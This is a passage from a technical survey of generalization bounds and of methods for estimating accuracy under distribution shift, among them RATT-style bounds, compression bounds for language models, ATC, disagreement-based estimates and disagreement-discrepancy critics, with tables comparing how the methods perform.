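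*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports a bound that needs no surrogate. The method divides the input space into regions and adds a penalty to the training error that depends on how the examples are spread over the regions. Than and Phan calculated non-vacuous bounds for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters, including a bound of 30% for a network with a validation error of 20%. Bazinet and colleagues applied the same method to MNIST and CIFAR-10 and got bounds of 87% and 91%, close to the 90% error of random guessing.

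A more basic problem is that Than and Phan's theorem, as stated, cannot hold for every network trained on the data, so the 30% figure should not count as a guarantee. The penalty they compute does not depend on the network, so it would be the same for the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels. That network fitted 95.20% of its training labels, and with a penalty of at most 30 points, the bound would put its error on new examples at no more than 35%. If the new labels are random too, its true error is 99.9%.

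### Bounds for language models

RATT is a poor fit for language models that generate text. Each token, a word or piece of a word, comes from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so the factor *k* − 1 would make the bound too loose to be useful. Recent results for these models come mostly from compression.

The strongest bounds are those of Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using a method in which a program checks the model's answers and training reinforces the correct ones. The bound counts only the bits needed to describe what fine-tuning changed. They explain in a blog post, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, that with about 500,000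 training prompts the change has to fit into a few kilobytes. The smallest standard add-on for fine-tuning a model of this size is more than 500 times too large.

They solved this by fine-tuning a teacher model without a size limit and then training a student model to imitate it. The student's changes depend on a small set of adjustable numbers, which they rounded to five levels. The accuracy certified with 95% confidence was within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

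The guarantee covers only the student, which kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. It also requires the base model to be fixed before the training prompts are drawn. That condition would fail if Qwen's original training data contained some of those prompts, which come largely from public datasets.

Bounds for other language models are looser. Bazinet and colleagues bounded the loss of two models that classify Amazon reviews, using a measure of loss that cannot exceed 0.18. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the bound was 0.059 and the measured loss was 0.012. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152, close to the maximum, although the measured loss was 0.010.

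*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a language model's loss in predicting the next token, measured in bits, where lower is better. For GPT-2 Small, guessing uniformly among all tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits, the bound is 14.84, and the loss measured on the sample is 7.37. For Gemma-2B, the figures are 17.97, 13.60 and 6.43. Both bounds are better than guessing, but they are about twice the measured loss, so much worse models could also satisfy them.

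### Random labels as a measure of memorization

Random labels can also show how much a network memorizes when it trains only on correct labels. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image a second, random label and added an extra output layer that learned to predict that label from the network's internal features. Only this layer trained on the random labels, so the network's performance on the real task did not change.

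On ImageNet, Becker and colleagues used 100,000 possible random labels, so guessing would almost never succeed. By the end of training, the extra layer correctly predicted about 70% of the images' random labels, because the network's features had become specific enough to identify most individual images. They treat this accuracy as a practical stand-in for Rademacher complexity, and found that standard techniques against overfitting, including weight decay, reduced it.

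They then trained networks to make the random labels unpredictable. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. They think this is because memorizing individual examples helps when a dataset has too few examples of each kind to reveal the general pattern. Consistent with this, suppressing memorization stopped helping on ImageNet when they kept only a small part of the training images.

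The method does not bound the population error. Its score describes what an extra layer could extract from the network's features, whereas RATT's bound depends on the network's own predictions. A network's features can contain enough detail to identify its training images even when the network predicts correctly on most new ones.

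## Later methods for predicting accuracy on changed data

RATT's bound applies only when new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. In practice the distribution often changes, which researchers call *distribution shift*. For example, a network trained on daytime photographs may have to classify photographs taken at night, and its accuracy will usually fall. The *source* is the distribution of the training data, and the *target* is the distribution of the data the model is used on.

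Labels for target data are often missing or expensive, so several groups have tried to predict a model's accuracy from unlabeled target examples. Most of their methods give an estimate that may be too high or too low by an unknown amount. A few give an upper limit on the error, as RATT does, under certain assumptions. All four of RATT's authors worked on this problem, but much of the later work comes from other groups.

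### Disagreement between two training runs

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021), which Zico Kolter co-wrote after also co-writing RATT, proposed a way to estimate error that needs no labels beyond the training set. The developer trains the same kind of network twice on the same data with different random seeds, which change the initial weights and the order of the examples. The networks' estimated error is the rate at which they disagree on unlabeled examples.

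On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so the disagreement rate slightly underestimated the error. The estimate remained fairly accurate even for networks that were wrong more than half the time. This is surprising because two networks that are each wrong on 10% of examples could make identical mistakes and never disagree, or make mistakes on different examples and disagree on up to 20%.

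These networks had fitted nearly all their training labels. As Jiang and colleagues point out, RATT's bound is vacuous for such networks. Disagreement works with ordinary training, but it comes with a guarantee only if the developer already knows that the networks are *calibrated*.

Calibration here is a property of the whole collection of networks that different seeds would produce. Suppose that, for each image in some group, 70% of the networks would answer "cat" and 30% would answer "dog". The collection is calibrated if 70% of those images are cats and 30% are dogs. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on an image with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the collection is calibrated, the probability that one network is wrong is also 0.42, the sum of the probabilities that it answers "cat" for a dog (0.7 × 0.3) and "dog" for a cat (0.3 × 0.7). The two probabilities are equal for every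 other split of the votes too, so the average disagreement equals the average error.

The theorem concerns averages over many training runs, but in the experiments a single pair of runs was enough. Jiang and Baek report in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) that disagreement varied very little from pair to pair, and that nobody has explained why.

A more serious objection is that the argument is circular. Kirsch and Gal (2022) show in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the disagreement rate is the error that the collection of networks predicts for itself, so it matches the true error only if those predictions are accurate on the data in question. Checking this requires labels for that data. They also find that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, which is when a developer most needs the estimate.

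Jiang and colleagues found mixed results under distribution shift. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement approximately matched error in all but three of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

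### Average Thresholded Confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) presents a method for shifted data that works with a single trained network. Saurabh Garg, Sivaraman Balakrishnan and Zachary Lipton had previously worked on RATT, and their coauthors Behnam Neyshabur and Hanie Sedghi were at Google Research.

The method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), computes a confidence score for each example from the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the possible categories. The score can be the highest of these probabilities, for example. The developer then chooses a threshold using a labeled holdout set from the source. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of the holdout examples, the threshold is set so that 10% of them score below it. If 25% of the target examples score below the same threshold, ATC predicts an accuracy of 75%.

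ATC works as long as the number of examples below the threshold matches the number of errors on both the source and the target, even if those examples aren't the ones the network gets wrong. This is a weaker requirement than calibration, where an average confidence of 80% has to mean an accuracy of 80%.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with other estimates on image and text datasets. The table gives the average difference between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points. ATC's confidence score here is based on entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities. Before applying ATC and average confidence, they rescaled the probabilities to improve calibration on the source data.

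| Target data | ATC | Two-run disagreement | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 0.80 | 6.23 | 6.02 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 4.89 | 6.32 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 2.85 | 4.77 | 6.89 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.59 | 17.87 | 2.38 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subgroups | 10.26 | 16.63 | 16.14 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 18.26 | 29.56 | 29.87 |

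ATC was the most accurate of the three methods in every row, but its error in the last row, on Nonliving-26, was 18 points, which is too large for most decisions about whether to use a model. Nonliving-26 combines ImageNet's categories of objects into 26 broader ones, and the target images in that row show kinds of object that were missing from training. For example, a network might learn "vehicle" from cars and buses and then have to recognize tractors.

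ATC can also fail in a simple mathematical model. Garg and colleagues studied a classifier that uses one reliable feature and one that just happens to match the label in the source data, such as grass in photographs of cows. They proved that, given enough data, ATC's estimate stays correct when the misleading feature becomes more or less common in each category. But if the reliable feature's values move closer to the boundary between the categories, ATC overestimates the accuracy.

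### Why no method works for every shift

The same paper proves that a method can determine the target accuracy of every classifier only if its assumptions about the shift determine how likely each label is for each target input. Without such assumptions, two situations with different accuracies can produce exactly the same observable data, even with unlimited labeled source data and unlimited unlabeled target data.

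Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two common assumptions. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. Under *label shift*, the mix of labels changes but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difference. At the source hospital, half the patients are ill. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones. A classifier that diagnoses illness whenever there is a shadow is wrong 20% of the time. At the target hospital, no diagnoses are available. There, 42% of X-rays show a shadow, compared with 60% at the source.

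- Under label shift, the target hospital has fewer ill patients. For 42% of X-rays to show a shadow, 20% of patients must be ill. The classifier misses 10% of them and wrongly diagnoses 30% of the healthy patients, so its error is 26%.
- Under covariate shift, a shadow means what it did before. At the source, 75% of patients with a shadow were ill, as were 12.5% of those without one. The classifier is therefore wrong about 25% of the patients with a shadow and 12.5% of the rest, and its error is about 18%.

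More X-rays would not show which of these is right, so the developer needs diagnoses from the target hospital or other knowledge of what changed. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance commonly assume covariate shift.

### Estimates that use other signals

Researchers later tried to improve these estimates by using more of the network's output or information from outside the network. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) combines confidence with *dispersity*, how widely the predictions are spread across the categories. A network that labels almost every target image "dog" has probably failed, even if its confidence is high.

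Their preferred score is the *nuclear norm* of a table of the network's probabilities, with a row for each example and a column for each category. The norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how strongly the table varies in different directions. It is high only when the network is confident and predicts many different categories.

Across four groups of image tests, the nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.984 with true accuracy, compared with 0.891 for ATC. An R² of 1 means that accuracy and score lie exactly on a straight line. Much of the difference came from particular networks, such as ConvNeXt, for which the nuclear norm had an R² of 0.967 on corrupted ImageNet images and ATC had 0.409. On a set of simulated three-dimensional effects, such as fog and camera motion, ATC was slightly better on average.

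Even when R² is high, the score has to be converted into an accuracy estimate. Deng and colleagues did this by fitting a line on labeled images that they had artificially corrupted, and the line may not hold for other kinds of shift. The score also became less reliable when the rarest category was less than 40% as common as the most common one. In such data, even a perfect classifier would predict some categories much more often than others.

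Two methods from 2026 use outside information. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the network's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and measures how well the network agrees with the combination. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a separate program to predict accuracy from examples of earlier shifts, which requires labeled data from those shifts. The impossibility result still applies to both methods, so the first relies on the general-purpose model being right about the target data, and the second relies on new shifts resembling earlier ones.

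### A bound from a worst-case critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that ATC overestimated accuracy in 70% of their main tests, by an average of 8.4 points in those cases. An estimate can be accurate on average and still be too high most of the time, so they returned to upper bounds on the error.

A network's error on the target equals its error on the source plus the increase from source to target. The developer can measure the source error on a holdout set but cannot measure the increase without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg use a pessimistic estimate of the increase instead. They train another classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the network on source examples and disagree with it on target examples. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the critic's rate of disagreement with the network on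 the target minus its rate on the source. If the critic were right about every label, the network's error would increase by exactly this amount.

Let E_S and E_T be the network's source and target errors, and D_S and D_T the rates at which the critic disagrees with it on source and target examples. With *n_S* source examples and *n_T* target examples, the bound is

E_T ≤ E_S + (D_T − D_S) + √((n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T)),

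with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose a network has a source error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source examples and 27% of target examples. With 5,000 examples from each distribution and a δ of 0.01, the allowance for chance is 4.8 points. The target error is then at most about 40%. Unlike RATT's finite-sample term, this allowance does not grow with the number of categories.

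The critic has to be simple, because a sufficiently flexible one could agree with the network on every source example and disagree on every target example, and the bound would always be vacuous. Rosenfeld and Garg use a linear critic, which takes as input either the network's internal features or its *logits*, the scores that the network converts into probabilities.

The bound then assumes that the network's true increase in error is no larger than the critic's disagreement discrepancy. This means that the real labels are no worse for the network than the worst simple alternative that training could find. In defense of this assumption, Rosenfeld and Garg point out that nobody chooses the real labels to make the network fail, and cite evidence that a linear classifier on a network's existing features can often do well on shifted data.

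Like RATT's overfitting assumption, this premise only requires one quantity not to exceed another, and a developer cannot check it with the data the method uses. Each guarantee also rests mostly on its premise. Rosenfeld and Garg note that theirs is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from the allowance for chance. But RATT's assumption concerns how training responds to wrong labels, while the premise about the critic concerns the target data, which can change in ways the training procedure cannot rule out. Success on past shifts is therefore weaker evidence that the critic premise will hold on the next one than past success is for RATT's assumption.

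Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets with a δ of 0.01. When the critic used the network's features, the bound held in every case but was 28 points from the true error on average. When the critic used logits instead, the average distance fell to 15 points and the bound held in 98.9% of cases. Some targets had as few as 68 examples, and at that size the bound's allowance for chance alone is at least 18 points.

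These figures exclude networks trained with *domain-adversarial* methods, for which the logit-based bound held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because such methods use unlabeled target data during training to give source and target examples similar representations inside the network. A critic must distinguish the two kinds of example to agree with the network on source data and disagree with it on target data, so this training makes the discrepancy small even if the network's target error is high.

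A small number of target labels can do as well as the logit-based bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 100 randomly chosen, labeled target examples give a margin of 15 points with 99% confidence, for any kind of shift. The critic is useful when even those labels are unavailable, for example when a developer must decide about a new target before anyone can label it.

### Attempts to improve the critic

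Mishra and Liu (2025) tried to tighten the bound in *ODD*. They noticed that when source and target examples overlap, training pushes the critic to both agree and disagree with the network on similar inputs, which can make the critic disagree more than necessary. So they trained a classifier to distinguish source from target inputs, and gave less weight to disagreement on target examples that look like source examples. This requires the further assumption that errors within the overlap contribute no more to the target error than to the source error.

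With logits and without domain-adversarial training, the average distance between the bound and the true accuracy fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points. But the share of valid bounds fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, although at most 1% should fail at the chosen δ of 0.01. Mishra and Liu suspect that their method sometimes overestimates the overlap. A developer who wants a guarantee may prefer the original method, because its bounds are looser but hold more often.

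In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem, that the critic may not disagree enough. The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot maximize it directly and uses a smooth substitute called a loss. Marchant and colleagues proved that with more than two categories, the losses in use can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data and an unlimited choice of critics.

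The error occurs where source and target overlap. To maximize the discrepancy, the critic should disagree with the network on every input that is more common in the target than in the source. With ten categories, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss favors disagreement only on inputs that are at least 1.8 times as common in the target. On inputs between 1 and 1.8 times as common, the critic agrees when it should disagree, which makes the discrepancy too small and can make the bound invalid.

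Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that penalizes only the probability the critic gives to the network's answer. Across 130 combinations of shifts and models, it found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. They also state a theorem that optimizing this loss always leads to the largest discrepancy in the limit, but this seems to need a further condition, because the loss does not control how the critic divides the remaining probability. For example, with three categories, a critic could give 40% to the network's answer and 30% to each alternative. This is optimal under the new loss for an input that is 1.5 times as common in the target, but the critic's top answer then agrees with the network when it should disagree.

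In their replication, both losses produced invalid bounds more often than allowed when δ was small. The tests included domain-adversarial networks, which may explain some of the failures. A better loss can find a more pessimistic critic, but the real labels may still be worse than that critic.

### A bound with a smaller unavoidable term

Long-standing theoretical bounds include this dependence on the real labels as an explicit term called the *joint error*. It is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in a chosen class can achieve. For a classifier with the lowest possible source error, the classical bound on target error is the sum of that source error, the joint error, and a discrepancy between the two distributions.

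*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) shows how to remove the source error from this sum for problems with two categories. For each classifier *f* in the class, the method subtracts the error of *f* on the source from the rate at which the predictor *h* disagrees with *f* on the target. The largest result is called the *shift multiaccuracy error* of *h*. It involves source labels but no target labels.

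The proof is short. Let *f* be the classifier that achieves the joint error. As with the surrogate networks of Bazinet and colleagues, the target error of *h* is at most the target error of *f* plus the rate at which the two disagree. By definition, that rate is at most the source error of *f* plus the shift multiaccuracy error. Adding the two errors of *f* gives

target error of *h* ≤ joint error + shift multiaccuracy error.

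Suppose the distributions are identical and the best classifier in the class is wrong 5% of the time. The joint error is then 10%, because it counts the same 5% twice. The classical bound allows 15%, while the new one allows 10% plus a small amount that more data can reduce.

The developer still cannot calculate the bound, because the joint error depends on target labels. Stavropoulos also shows that the number of examples needed to guarantee a small shift multiaccuracy error depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class. The result is not yet a practical certificate for large networks because their complexity is so high.

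### What each method needs

The methods differ in what a developer must train and which labels they need. All of them require unlabeled examples from the distribution on which they predict accuracy.

| Method | Extra training | Labels beyond the training set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATT | Retrain the network on the mixture | None | Bound for the same distribution |
| Two-run disagreement | Train a second copy | None | Estimate, less reliable under shift |
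| ATC | None | Source holdout set | Estimate under shift |
| Nuclear norm | None | Labeled shifted data, which can be artificial | Score that a fitted line converts into an estimate |
| Disagreement discrepancy | Train a linear critic | Source holdout set | Bound under shift, given an assumption |
| ODD | Train a critic and a source-target classifier | Source holdout set | Tighter but less reliable bound |
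| Shift multiaccuracy | Train a new predictor | None | Bound with a term that nobody can measure without target labels |

ATC and the critic-based bounds need the labeled holdout set that RATT was designed to avoid. In principle, a developer without one could substitute RATT's bound for the measured source error in Rosenfeld and Garg's formula, since measuring the critic's disagreements requires no labels. The resulting bound would depend on both unproved assumptions and include both allowances for chance, so it would often be too loose to be useful.
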